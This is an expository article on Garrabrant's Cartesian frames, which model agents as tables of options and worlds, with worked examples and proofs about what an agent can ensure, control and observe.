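# Control, observation and time in Cartesian frames

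## How a Cartesian frame describes an agent

A Cartesian frame describes an agent mathematically as a table. The rows list the ways the agent could choose to be, the columns list the ways everything else could be, and each cell holds the world that results from that row and column. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI), introduced the idea in twelve posts on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The series ran from 22 October to 11 November 2020 and began with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a paper by Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, followed in September 2021. Garrabrant (2021) said when announcing it that his co-authors had rewritten the material for philosophers. The paper covers only part of the framework and leaves out observation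 and time, so the 2020 posts remain the main source for both.

The posts begin by criticising the usual model of an agent, in which the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised design for a perfectly rational learner, has this form. The model takes the input and output channels as basic and builds everything else about the agent on them. Garrabrant objects that this treats the boundary between agent and environment as a basic feature of the world, with simple and stable interactions across it, and that it commits the modeller to one way of dividing the world into variables. For example, the modeller must decide at the outset whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

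*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* assumes that an agent chooses freely between options, that those options correspond in some way to histories of the world, and that two histories may count as the same under a coarse description. It then has to derive inputs, outputs and persistence through time from these assumptions.

### Writing down a frame

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · is a function that takes an agent option a and an environment option e and returns a world a·e. When both sets are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each a and a column for each e. A world in W may appear in several cells or in none. Garrabrant calls the agent's options "possible agents" and avoids the word "actions" because an option can specify far more about the agent than a bodily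 movement.

To write a frame down, one chooses the worlds, lists the agent's and the environment's options, and fills in the cells. Suppose a person leaving the house may or may not carry an umbrella, and the day may be rainy or sunny. If only these two facts matter, there are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). Suppose first that the person does not know the weather. The agent's options are then u and n, and the environment's are rain and sun. The resulting table, called the blind umbrella frame, has two rows and two columns.

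| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (carry) | ur | us |
| **n** (do not carry) | nr | ns |

If the person looks out of the window first, the worlds and columns stay the same, but the rows change. The person can now respond to the weather, and a row has to give a world in every column, so each row must specify what the person does in rain and what they do in sun. Two choices for rain and two for sun make four rows.

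| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (always carry) | ur | us |
| **n** (never carry) | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** (carry only in rain) | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** (carry only in sun) | nr | us |

In the slides for his talk *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) builds the sighted frame in this way, by joining a one-column frame for rain to a one-column frame for sun and letting the agent pick a row from each. With three kinds of weather there would be 2³ = 8 rows, and in general k possible actions and m distinguishable situations give kᵐ rows.

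So the rows of the sighted frame are policies, that is, complete rules for what to do in each situation. Even u is a policy, and now means "carry the umbrella whatever the window shows". Garrabrant does not treat u and n as more basic than the other two rows, "match the rain" and "match the sun". Those two can be built from u and n, but u can equally be built from them, by following the first when it rains and the second when it is sunny.

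The window appears only as extra rows, and neither table contains an act of looking or a signal from the window. Garrabrant accordingly defines observation in terms of the agent's options. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one where the fact holds and the other where it does not.

This makes it easy to leave out options by mistake. A modeller who knows that the person can see the weather may still list only u and n, since those are the only two things the person can physically do. The result is the blind frame. Nothing in the notation reveals the error, and every later calculation will describe a person who cannot see the weather. The same mistake is easy to make with longer processes. In a game of chess, an option for White is a full plan with a reply to everything Black might do, not just an opening move, and the worlds in the cells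 are whole games.

A column can describe an environment that responds to what the agent does, so it is a similar mistake to read every column as a fixed state of the environment. Garrabrant describes the environment as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". Suppose the person leaves the house with a companion who also owns an umbrella and who decides whether to carry it after seeing what the person has done. Two letters label each world, the person's choice and then the companion's, with y for carrying and n for not carrying. In the four possible columns, the companion always carries, never carries, copies the person, or does the opposite.

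| | always carries | never carries | copies | does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **person carries** | yy | yn | yy | yn |
| **person does not carry** | ny | nn | nn | ny |

In the last two columns, the companion copies the person, so the person's choice decides whether the companion stays dry. Without those columns, the companion's umbrella would seem, like the weather, to be settled whatever the person does, and the frame would support false conclusions about what the person can treat as given.

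### Partitions, coarser worlds and duplicate rows

Worlds in this framework are usually complete histories, which hold far more detail than most questions need. A partition of W divides the worlds into non-overlapping parts that together cover W. It works like a question about the world, with one part for each answer. For the four umbrella worlds, the question "what is the weather?" gives the partition {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, and "is there an umbrella?" gives {ur, us}, {nr, ns}. One partition refines another if each of its parts lies inside a single part of the other. The partition into four single worlds refines both the weather and umbrella partitions, since knowing the exact world answers both questions. The weather partition does not refine the umbrella partition, because knowing that it rains does not settle whether there is an umbrella.

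Coarsening applies the same idea to a whole frame. It uses a function p that maps each detailed world to a less detailed one. The agent's and the environment's options stay the same, and each entry a·e becomes p(a·e). If only the person's clothes matter, p maps nr to "wet" and the other three worlds to "dry", and the two umbrella frames become:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (blind and sighted) | dry | dry |
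| **n** (blind and sighted) | wet | dry |
| **u↔r** (sighted only) | dry | dry |
| **u↔s** (sighted only) | wet | dry |

In the sighted frame, u and u↔r are now the same row, and so are n and u↔s. Without the duplicates, the sighted and blind frames are the same table. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting every repeated row and column leaves identical tables, except perhaps for the names and order of the rows and columns. Rows or columns can be deleted first, but the worlds themselves must match. The original blind and sighted frames are not equivalent, because neither has any duplicates and one has twice as many rows as the other. They became equivalent only when the description of the world became too coarse to register the difference made by looking out of the window.

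Garrabrant usually works up to this equivalence, for a philosophical reason. An agent that decides whether to go for a walk or stay at home, and whether to think about red or green, has four options. If the worlds include the agent's thoughts, all four rows differ. If they do not, the rows coincide in pairs and two are redundant. Whether the colour of a thought counts as a distinct option thus depends on what the worlds include, so the modeller need not decide separately what the agent's "true" options are.

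### The table as a game

A Cartesian frame is laid out like the normal form of a two-player game, a table in which each row is a strategy for one player, each column is a strategy for the other, and each cell holds a pair of payoffs. In a frame, each cell holds a world instead. If U₁ and U₂ are functions that give the value of each world to the agent and to the environment, replacing every world w with the pair (U₁(w), U₂(w)) turns the frame into a normal-form game. This replacement is another coarsening. Garrabrant concedes that it is a bit odd to give the environment a utility function.

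His example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder 6 or 3 out of 12, and the responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The normal form below is from the responder's side, with the proposer's payoff first in each cell.

| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **accept either** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **accept only 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **accept only 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
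| **reject either** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rows follow the pattern of the sighted umbrella frame because the responder sees the offer before answering it. The pattern would match exactly if the cells held full histories, such as "offered 6 and accepted". But the cells hold payoffs, and the pair 0, 0 appears in both columns, so no set of payoff pairs corresponds to the offer being 6. One therefore cannot ask whether the responder observes that the offer was 6. The choice of worlds, which is the first step in writing down a frame, limits the questions one can ask about the frame afterwards.

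Games also have an extensive form, a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at each move. Turning the tree into a table is routine, but Garrabrant wants to do the reverse. He proposes to delete the labels, keep only the pattern of which pairs of options lead to the same world, and ask when one can infer the order of the moves and the information behind them from that pattern. He compares the project with Judea Pearl's work on causality, which derives a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution over a set of variables. Garrabrant also hopes to derive the variables, which Pearl's method takes as given.

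A table does not preserve all the information in the tree. The blind umbrella frame describes both a person who packs the night before, when the weather has yet to form, and a person who packs at noon behind drawn curtains, because both cases have the same two rows and two columns. Any order recovered from a frame is an order of dependence, which may differ from the order in time. The sighted frame has such an order because some rows make the umbrella depend on the weather, while no column makes the weather depend on the umbrella.

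A Cartesian frame resembles a game, but it describes only what an agent could do. It has no utilities, so the umbrella tables don't rank staying dry above getting wet. It also has no probabilities, so the tables don't specify whether rain is more likely than sun. The frame assumes that the agent can choose any row, but doesn't specify which one the agent will or should choose. Garrabrant leaves room to add utilities and facts about what the agent actually does later, and he has mentioned randomised strategies as a possible extension.

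Cartesian frames are exactly the objects already known in mathematics as Chu spaces, which belong to category theory and have close ties to linear logic. Garrabrant renamed them to mark his reading of the rows as an agent's options, and because that reading raises different mathematical questions. Like any Chu space, a frame has a dual, made by swapping its rows and columns, in which the old environment is the agent. Apart from its labels, the companion's table above is the dual of the sighted umbrella table, with the companion as the agent instead of the person at the window.

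## Working out what an agent can ensure, prevent and control

Since a Cartesian frame has no output channel, Garrabrant asks which facts about the world the agent can force to be true or false. Each fact corresponds to the set S of possible worlds in which it holds. For example, "there is an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. An agent that can force one fact can also force everything that follows from it. The modeller therefore doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is mouth movements or words, because both count if the speaker can guarantee both.

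For a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, the definitions are:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e is in S for every e in E}

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e is outside S for every e in E}

Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

The order of "some" and "every" matters because the agent must have a single row that works against all the columns. If the agent can respond to the environment, its rows already include those responses, as in the sighted umbrella frame.

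### The calculation

The first step is to list the worlds that appear in each row. A set S is ensurable if it contains all the worlds in at least one row. It is preventable if at least one row has no worlds in S. This happens exactly when the complement of S (all the worlds outside S) is ensurable, so taking the complement of every ensurable set gives the preventable sets. The controllable sets are those that are both ensurable and preventable.

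In the blind umbrella frame, the row sets are {ur, us} for carrying the umbrella and {nr, ns} for leaving it. The four three-world sets and W each contain at least one of these, so seven sets are ensurable in total. Their complements are the seven preventable sets: {nr, ns}, {ur, us}, the four single worlds and the empty set. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are both ensurable and preventable, so the person controls only whether there is an umbrella. Four of the sixteen subsets of W are neither: the two weather facts, {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, and the two facts about whether the umbrella suits the weather, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}.

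The sighted frame adds the rows u↔r and u↔s, whose row sets are {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. The person can now both ensure and prevent each of these sets, and so controls whether the umbrella suits the weather as well as whether there is an umbrella. This makes four controllable sets. The two weather facts are the only sets the person can neither ensure nor prevent.

Garrabrant's third example adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every entry in that column is the same new world, m.

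| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

The slides for *Cartesian Frames* list nine ensurable sets here, and every one contains m. No preventable set contains m, since m is in every row, so nothing is controllable. More generally, a controllable set contains all of one row and none of another, so to show that an agent controls nothing, it is enough to check that every two rows share a world.

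| Frame | Subsets of W | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable | Neither ensurable nor preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| **Sighted** | 16 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| **Sighted, with meteor** | 32 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

### Whether outputs should be ensurables or controllables

The meteor agent cannot ensure that it will exist, but it can ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that there is either an umbrella or a meteor. It can also prevent {ur, us}, since nobody carries an umbrella in m. Garrabrant acknowledges that one could count an agent's ensurables as its outputs, perhaps together with its preventables, which would avoid the odd result that an agent has no outputs if there is any chance it was never born.

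The same difficulty arises without a meteor in the coarse version of the umbrella frames, where the only worlds are "wet" and "dry". The person can ensure staying dry by taking the umbrella, but cannot ensure getting wet, because it may be sunny. So "dry" is ensurable but not controllable, although most people would say that someone with an umbrella controls whether they stay dry.

Ensurability is also closer than control to one standard philosophical account of action. The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* cites the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who defines an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". This definition requires only that the agent can make the proposition true, not that the agent can also make it false.

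An agent can ensure things it has no influence over. Suppose a frame has a single row and it rains in every column. The agent has no choice to make, but "it rains" is ensurable because the only row lies inside the set of worlds where it rains. Control also requires preventability, which rules out this case. If a frame has at least one column, an agent with only one option controls nothing, because a single row cannot lie both wholly inside a set S and wholly outside it.

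Garrabrant says he emphasizes controllables because they have other nice features. One is that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact, as long as the frame has at least one column. Ensurables lack this property, since any agent with at least one option can both ensure and observe the trivial fact W.

His other reason is that one can recover the missing control by making an assumption explicit. Assuming a fact means keeping only the columns in which it holds whatever the agent does. If one assumes that there is no meteor, the third column disappears and the agent again controls the four facts from the sighted frame. (Strictly there are now eight controllable sets, because m is still a member of W and one can add it to each of the four without changing anything that could happen.)

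Assuming that it rains has a similar effect on the problem of staying dry. In the detailed blind frame, this assumption leaves one column, in which u gives ur and n gives nr, so the person can both ensure and prevent staying dry. The modeller has to make the assumption before coarsening the worlds to "wet" and "dry", because "it rains" is not a set of those worlds. Controllability is the better measure of whether a fact is up to the agent, but it is strict, and the agent's choice can make a difference even when nothing is controllable.

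### What happens when the frame or the fact changes

Giving an agent more rows, or its environment fewer columns, never reduces what the agent can ensure, prevent or control, as long as the remaining cells stay the same. If S is ensurable, some row lies wholly inside S. Adding rows leaves that row in place, and deleting columns only removes some of its cells, so the rest still lies inside S. The same argument with "outside" in place of "inside" covers prevention, and the two together cover control. The reverse changes can reduce what the agent can ensure, prevent or control, as the meteor column shows.

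Ensurables are closed under supersets, meaning that every superset of an ensurable set is also ensurable. This is because a row that lies inside a set S also lies inside every superset of S. Preventables are closed under subsets, because a row that avoids S also avoids every subset of S.

Controllable sets are not closed under supersets or subsets. In the blind frame, {ur, us} is controllable. Its superset {ur, us, ns}, in which the person stays dry, is ensurable but not preventable. Its subset {ur} is preventable but not ensurable, because the person cannot make it rain. The complement of a controllable set is always controllable, because ensuring a set is the same as preventing its complement.

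An agent also cannot always ensure two facts together, even if it controls each one. The sighted person controls whether there is an umbrella, {ur, us}, and whether it suits the weather, {ur, ns}. Both facts hold only in ur, and no row guarantees ur because the person does not control the weather. Ctrl(C) therefore lists facts that the agent can settle individually, but not necessarily all at once.

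*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) adds that if the agent can ensure S, the environment cannot prevent S. The environment's options here are the columns, as in the dual frame. If the environment could prevent S, a row with every world in S would cross a column with every world outside S, and the world in the shared cell would be both in S and not in S. The converse fails, because the blind person cannot ensure that the umbrella suits the weather even though neither rain nor sun prevents it.

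An agent with no rows can ensure nothing. If there is at least one row but no columns, the agent can ensure and prevent every set, even the empty set, because there are no cells to check. With exactly one column, the agent controls any set that contains some but not all of the worlds in that column. For example, treating the umbrella carrier and the weather as a single agent gives four rows and one column, and that agent controls fourteen of the sixteen subsets.

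### Comparing agents with morphisms

The rule about adding rows and deleting columns compares two frames only when one is a trimmed version of the other. Morphisms, the maps between frames in category theory, allow a more general comparison. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that for every a in A and f in F:

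a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

The function g translates the first agent's options into options for the second agent, and h translates the second environment's options into options for the first environment. The equation requires that an option for the first agent and an option for the second environment lead to the same world whichever of the two is translated. One can think of a morphism as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game while each side still faces options from its own frame.

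The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The frame uses numbers for how much she likes each outcome in place of worlds. In rain, cloud and sun, the seaside road gives 1, 5 and 7, and the highway gives 5 in all three. She then discovers a country road that gives 6 in all weathers. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one that sends each old road and each kind of weather to itself. It works because these roads give the same values in both frames; the seaside road in rain, for example, gives 1 in each. Nothing has to map to the country road. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because the country road would have to map to one of the old roads, and neither of them ever gives 6.

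Garrabrant expresses ensurability in these terms using a frame called 1_S. It has one agent option, b, and one environment option for each world s in S, with b⋆s = s, so its table is a single row listing the worlds of S. He describes the agent as a passive observer with a promise that the world will be in S. A set S is ensurable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C.

To prove this, suppose first that there is a morphism (g, h) from 1_S to C. The function g picks out one row of C, g(b), and h sends each column e of C to a world in S. The equation becomes

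g(b)·e = b⋆h(e) = h(e)

for every e. Each world in the row g(b) is therefore in S, so S is ensurable. For the other direction, suppose that some row a of C lies inside S. Set g(b) = a and h(e) = a·e. This h is a legitimate function into S because the row lies inside S, and the equation holds because both sides equal a·e.

The person stays dry in the worlds S = {ur, us, ns}, and the frame 1_S has the single row ur, us, ns. In the blind frame, if g picks u, then h must send rain to ur and sun to us. Both are in S, so the morphism exists. If g picks n, then h would have to send rain to nr, which is not in S. The blind frame therefore has exactly one such morphism, because u is the only row that keeps the person dry. The sighted frame has two, one for u and one for u↔r.

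This version is useful because morphisms can be chained together. If S is ensurable in C, there is a morphism from 1_S to C, and following it with a morphism from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D. So if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. The same holds for prevention, with the complement of S in place of S, and therefore for control. Garrabrant takes this to justify interpreting a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

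This covers cases that the rule about rows and columns does not. The companion with an umbrella, who responds to what the person does, had four policies when the person had two options. If the person gains a third option, such as staying at home, the companion needs a reply to that too and has eight policies. The new frame has more rows but also more columns. There is still a morphism from the old frame to the new one, in which g keeps the person's two old options and h drops the companion's reply to the third, so the person has lost no control.

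The result also gives a quick way to show that no morphism exists. In the comments on the post, Rob Bensinger listed frames that he thought had a morphism to a simple two-by-two frame, including that frame's dual. Garrabrant replied that the dual has no such morphism, because it has ensurables that the original lacks. In the dual of the blind umbrella frame, for example, the weather is the agent and can ensure {ur, nr}, which the person cannot ensure in the original.

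However, two frames can have the same ensurables with no morphism from one to the other. Suppose a player and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the only worlds are x, in which the coins match, and y, in which they do not. The player's frame has the rows (x, y) and (y, x), while a bystander's frame has the single row (x, y). Both can ensure only {x, y}. But a morphism from the player's frame to the bystander's would need a column in the player's table with x in both rows, and no column has that. Ensure, Prevent and Ctrl depend only on which worlds are in each row, while the existence of a morphism also depends on which worlds share a column.

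### Adding two frames together

The sum C ⊕ D describes an agent that chooses whether to be the agent of C or the agent of D. Its rows are the rows of C followed by the rows of D. Its columns are pairs (e, f), with e a column of C and f a column of D, because the environment needs a response ready for either choice. A row a from C gives a·e in the column (e, f), and a row b from D gives b⋆f.

If both frames have columns, each row of the sum contains the same worlds as before, though some now appear more than once. The ensurables of the sum are therefore those of C together with those of D: Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D). The only exception is the null frame, which has neither rows nor columns. Adding it to a frame with one cell leaves one row and no columns, so the agent ensures everything. Garrabrant suggests not counting null as a real frame.

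The post originally claimed that the same rule holds for controllables. In a comment, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, x and y. The first frame has the rows y, x and x, x. Its agent can ensure {x} but cannot prevent it, so it controls nothing. The second has the rows x, y and y, y. Its agent can prevent {x} but cannot ensure it, so it too controls nothing. Their sum is:

| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
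|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first frame, row 1** | y | y | x | x |
| **first frame, row 2** | x | x | x | x |
| **second frame, row 1** | x | y | x | y |
| **second frame, row 2** | y | y | y | y |

The combined agent can ensure {x} by choosing the second row and prevent it by choosing the fourth, so it controls {x}. Suppose x means that a lamp is on. A person at the wall switch can make sure the lamp is on or leave it to a flatmate. A person at the fuse box can make sure it is off by cutting the power, or leave it to the flatmate. Neither person controls whether the lamp is on, but someone who can choose between the two positions does.

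Garrabrant agreed, deleted the claim and blamed the error on the danger of "trivial" proofs. He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurables, for which the rule is correct, and that controllables came much later. Leaving null aside, the correct rule is that a set is controllable in C ⊕ D if it meets any of four conditions: it is controllable in C; it is controllable in D; it is ensurable in C and preventable in D; or it is preventable in C and ensurable in D. The original claim left out the last two.

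The post's definition of control contains a simpler counterexample. Garrabrant writes 2_S for the sum of 1_S and the corresponding frame for the complement of S, and shows that S is controllable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 2_S to C. Such a morphism picks out one row inside S and one row outside it. If S is neither empty nor all of W, each frame in the sum has one row and at least one column, so neither frame's agent controls anything. But the agent of 2_S controls S, because its only decision is whether the world will be in S.

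Controllables follow a simpler rule under the product C & D, in which the environment decides which of the two games is played. Each row of the product combines a row from C with a row from D and contains all the worlds of both. It lies inside S exactly when both of those rows lie inside S, and outside S exactly when both lie outside. The product's ensurables are therefore the sets ensurable in both frames, and its controllables are the sets controllable in both.

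The sighted umbrella frame is such a product, made from a rain frame and a sun frame, so we can count its controllable sets a second way. A set is controllable in the rain frame if it contains exactly one of ur and nr, and in the sun frame if it contains exactly one of us and ns. There are two choices for each pair, which gives four controllable sets, the same number as before.

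## Testing whether an agent can observe a fact

Control concerns facts that an agent can decide, while observation concerns facts that it can't decide but can respond to, as the person at the window responds to the weather. A frame has no input channel, so Garrabrant defines observation in terms of these responses.

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W, let S be a set of worlds, and let a₀ and a₁ be two of the agent's options. The definitions are:

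if(S, a₀, a₁) = the set of all a in A such that, for every e in E,

- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, and
- if a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e.

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a₀, a₁ in A, there is some a in if(S, a₀, a₁)}

A row in if(S, a₀, a₁) carries out the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". The set S is observable if the agent has such a row for every choice of a₀ and a₁. For example, u↔r is in if(rain, u, n), where "rain" stands for the set {ur, nr}. In the rain column u↔r gives ur, just as u does, and in the sun column it gives ns, just as n does. Whether a row a must match a₀ or a₁ in a given column depends on whether the world that a itself produces there is in S. This matters when the agent's choice affects whether S holds.

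The forum post *Knowledge is Freedom*, which predates the frames, defines knowledge in nearly the same way. An agent knows a fact if its available policies are "closed under conditionals dependent on that thing". For example, if an agent can press a red button or a green one, and it knows whether the sky is blue, then it can also press red if the sky is blue and green otherwise. In the post's main definition, a fact divides up the possible environments, so the agent's choice doesn't affect it. In a frame, however, a fact is a set of worlds, and the agent may help determine which world results. Testing for observation in a frame therefore takes two stages.

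### The two-stage test

The first stage, the column test, is to check that each column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. If any column contains worlds both inside and outside S, then S is not observable and there is no need to go further.

If S passes, the table's columns fall into two groups, those inside S and those outside it, so every row splits into an inside segment and an outside segment. The policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" is the row that combines the inside segment of a₀ with the outside segment of a₁. The second stage is to check whether the table contains this row for every choice of a₀ and a₁.

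In a finite table, one can check this by counting. Suppose there are p different inside segments, q different outside segments and k different rows. Each row joins one inside segment to one outside segment, so k cannot exceed p × q. The set S is observable exactly when k equals p × q, meaning that every combination appears.

In the blind umbrella frame, the rain column contains ur and nr, and the sun column contains us and ns. To pass the column test, a set must contain, for each column, both of its worlds or neither. Only four of the sixteen subsets of W do so: the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W. The set for "there is an umbrella", {ur, us}, fails because it contains ur but not nr, and both are in the rain column.

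The empty set and W are observable in every frame because the policy never has to switch between a₀ and a₁. For W it can always use a₀, and for the empty set it can always use a₁. The two weather facts are not observable in the blind frame. Rain has two inside segments, ur and nr, and two outside segments, us and ns, so the person would need four different rows, but the blind frame has only two. It lacks the rows (ur, ns), "carry the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it", and (nr, us). The only observable sets in this frame are therefore the empty set and W.

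The sighted frame has the same columns, so the same four sets pass the column test. This time its table has four different rows, the number required. The table below gives the row for each of the sixteen choices of a₀ and a₁.

| In rain, copy ↓ / in sun, copy → | u | n | u↔r | u↔s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| **n** | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |
| **u↔r** | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| **u↔s** | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |

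Every entry is a row the person already has, so rain is observable. Swapping a₀ and a₁ shows that sun is observable too. Obs therefore contains the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W.

The companion who also owns an umbrella shows why the responsive columns matter. The column for a companion who copies the person contains yy and nn. The person cannot observe "the companion carries an umbrella" because it holds in only one of those cells. If the modeller leaves out the two responsive columns, this fact passes the column test, but the person still fails the second stage because they have only two rows. When the companion is the agent, the person's two choices are the columns, and the companion has the 2 × 2 = 4 policies needed to observe what the person does.

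### Why a mixed column rules out observation

Suppose a frame has one column and two rows. Row a₀ gives the world w₀ and row a₁ gives w₁. Let S be {w₁}. A row in if(S, a₀, a₁) would have to follow the policy "if S holds, act so that S is false; if S does not hold, act so that S is true". A row that gives w₁ would have to match a₀, but a₀ gives w₀. A row that gives w₀ would have to match a₁, but a₁ gives w₁. So no row can carry out this policy.

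Giving the agent more options would not help, because the policy contradicts itself. The blind person's problem with the weather is different, because "carry the umbrella only if it rains" is a consistent policy that is not among the person's options.

The general proof has the same form. Suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then some row a₀ has a₀·e outside S, and some row a₁ has a₁·e inside S. Since S is observable, if(S, a₀, a₁) contains some a. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so an observable set cannot have a mixed column.

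The order of the two options matters here. In the one-column frame, if(S, a₁, a₀) is the policy "if S holds, act so that S is true; otherwise, act so that S is false". Both rows satisfy it, since each option produces the condition under which the policy selects it. A definition that required only one of the two orders could therefore count an agent as observing a fact that the agent alone decides.

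*Knowledge is Freedom* uses the same contradiction to show that an agent with at least two possible actions cannot know its own action. To know whether it does a, the agent would need a policy of doing b in environments where it does a, and doing a in environments where it does not. An agent cannot follow that policy in any consistent environment.

### Why extra options can remove an observation

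The second stage is needed because the weather in the blind frame passes the column test but is still unobservable. This stage requires the agent to have every combination of its options. Surprisingly, gaining an option can therefore make an observable fact unobservable, because the new option creates more combinations that the agent may lack.

Suppose the person in the umbrella frame begins with the single row u. With only one option there is nothing to switch between, so all sixteen subsets of W are observable. Adding n gives the blind frame, in which only two subsets are observable. Adding u↔r, which means carrying the umbrella only when it rains, still leaves two, because four rows are required and the frame has three. The missing row is "carry the umbrella only in the sun". Adding it gives the sighted frame, in which four subsets are observable.

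The three-row person can use the weather, and does so in the one way that most people would want to. But the definition also requires a policy of taking an umbrella only on sunny days. One defence is that rows list what an agent could do, and somebody who can see the rain could follow that policy, however silly it would be. This defence works for people who merely dislike an option, but less well for an agent built so that the option is unavailable. Such an agent may detect rain quite reliably and still fail the test.

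*Knowledge is Freedom* has a related example in which an agent faces a number from 1 to 4 and has time to work out either whether it is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. Four policies depend at most on whether the number is odd, and four depend at most on whether it is greater than 2. The two policies that always take the same action belong to both groups, so the agent has six in all. An agent that could only work out whether the number is odd would have just the first four, and would count as knowing whether it is odd. The agent with six policies has those four and two more, but does not count as knowing whether the number is odd. To do so, it would need sixteen policies, one for each combination of its four ways of acting on the odd numbers and its four ways of acting on the even ones.

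The same post points out that an agent can lose knowledge by committing in advance not to follow certain policies. If the sighted person rules out the policy of carrying an umbrella only in the sun, this deletes one row, and the person can no longer observe the weather. But a person who goes further and commits to a single row observes everything.

Deleting columns gives the environment fewer options, but it never makes the agent lose an observation. If a row carries out a conditional policy in every column, it still does so in the columns that remain. Deleting columns never reduces control either. Adding rows can reduce observation, but it never reduces control.

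### Combining observable facts

If an agent observes S and observes T, it also observes "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". In terms of sets, observables are closed under complement, union and intersection.

An agent that can observe S can also observe its complement. The policy "if not S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" is the same as "if S, do a₁; otherwise, do a₀", which the agent can carry out because it can observe S.

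For the union, take any a₀ and a₁. Because S is observable, there is a row a₂ in if(S, a₀, a₁). Because T is observable, there is a row a₃ in if(T, a₀, a₂). Now look at any column e. There are three cases:

- If a₃·e is in T, then a₃·e = a₀·e.
- If a₃·e is outside T but in S, then a₃·e = a₂·e. This world is in S, so a₂·e = a₀·e, and again a₃·e = a₀·e.
- If a₃·e is outside both, then a₃·e = a₂·e. This world is outside S, so a₂·e = a₁·e, and therefore a₃·e = a₁·e.

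So a₃ copies a₀ in the worlds of S ∪ T and a₁ in all others, as required. The intersection case follows from the other two results, because "S and T" is the complement of "not S or not T".

If W is finite, these rules imply that a partition of W describes everything an agent can observe. The part containing a given world is the intersection of all the observable sets that contain that world, and it is itself observable. The observable sets are exactly the unions of parts, so n parts give 2ⁿ observable sets. The sighted person's partition has two parts, rain and sun, which give four observable sets. The blind person's partition has one part, W itself, which gives two.

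In a Cartesian frame, an agent's observables include whatever it can work out by combining its observations, as well as the immediate sensory data found in a standard model of an agent. Controllable facts do not always combine this way, since an agent may control each of two facts but not whether both are true.

However, observables are not closed under supersets. "It rains or there is an umbrella" follows from "it rains", which the sighted person observes. But in the sun column, this statement holds in us and not in ns, so it fails the column test. The person can tell that the statement is true when it rains, but its truth depends on what they do when it is sunny.

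### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Two theorems in the slides for *Cartesian Frames* follow from the column test. The first is that no set is both controllable and observable if the frame has at least one column.

To prove this, suppose S is observable, ensurable and preventable, and pick any column e. Since S is preventable, some row a₀ has a₀·e outside S. Since S is ensurable, some row a₁ has a₁·e inside S. Column e is therefore mixed, so S is not observable, which contradicts the assumption.

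The theorem requires the environment to have at least one option because its proof uses a column. In a frame with rows but no columns, every set is both observable and controllable, because there are no cells to check. This is the only exception, since a frame without rows has no controllable sets.

The second theorem is that a set S is both ensurable and observable if and only if the agent has at least one row and S contains every world that appears in the table. So an agent can both guarantee and observe a fact only if the fact holds whatever the agent does.

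Suppose S is ensurable and observable. Then some row lies wholly inside S, so there is at least one row and every column contains a world in S. By the column test, every column lies wholly inside S, so the whole table does too. Conversely, suppose the agent has at least one row and the whole table lies inside S. Then any row ensures S. S is also observable because it always holds, so choosing a₀ implements the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁".

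In the sighted frame, W is the only set that is both ensurable and observable. Assuming that it rains leaves only the rain column, so rain is inevitable and the set {ur, nr} becomes both ensurable and observable. Similarly, an agent can both prevent and observe a fact only if that fact holds nowhere in the table.

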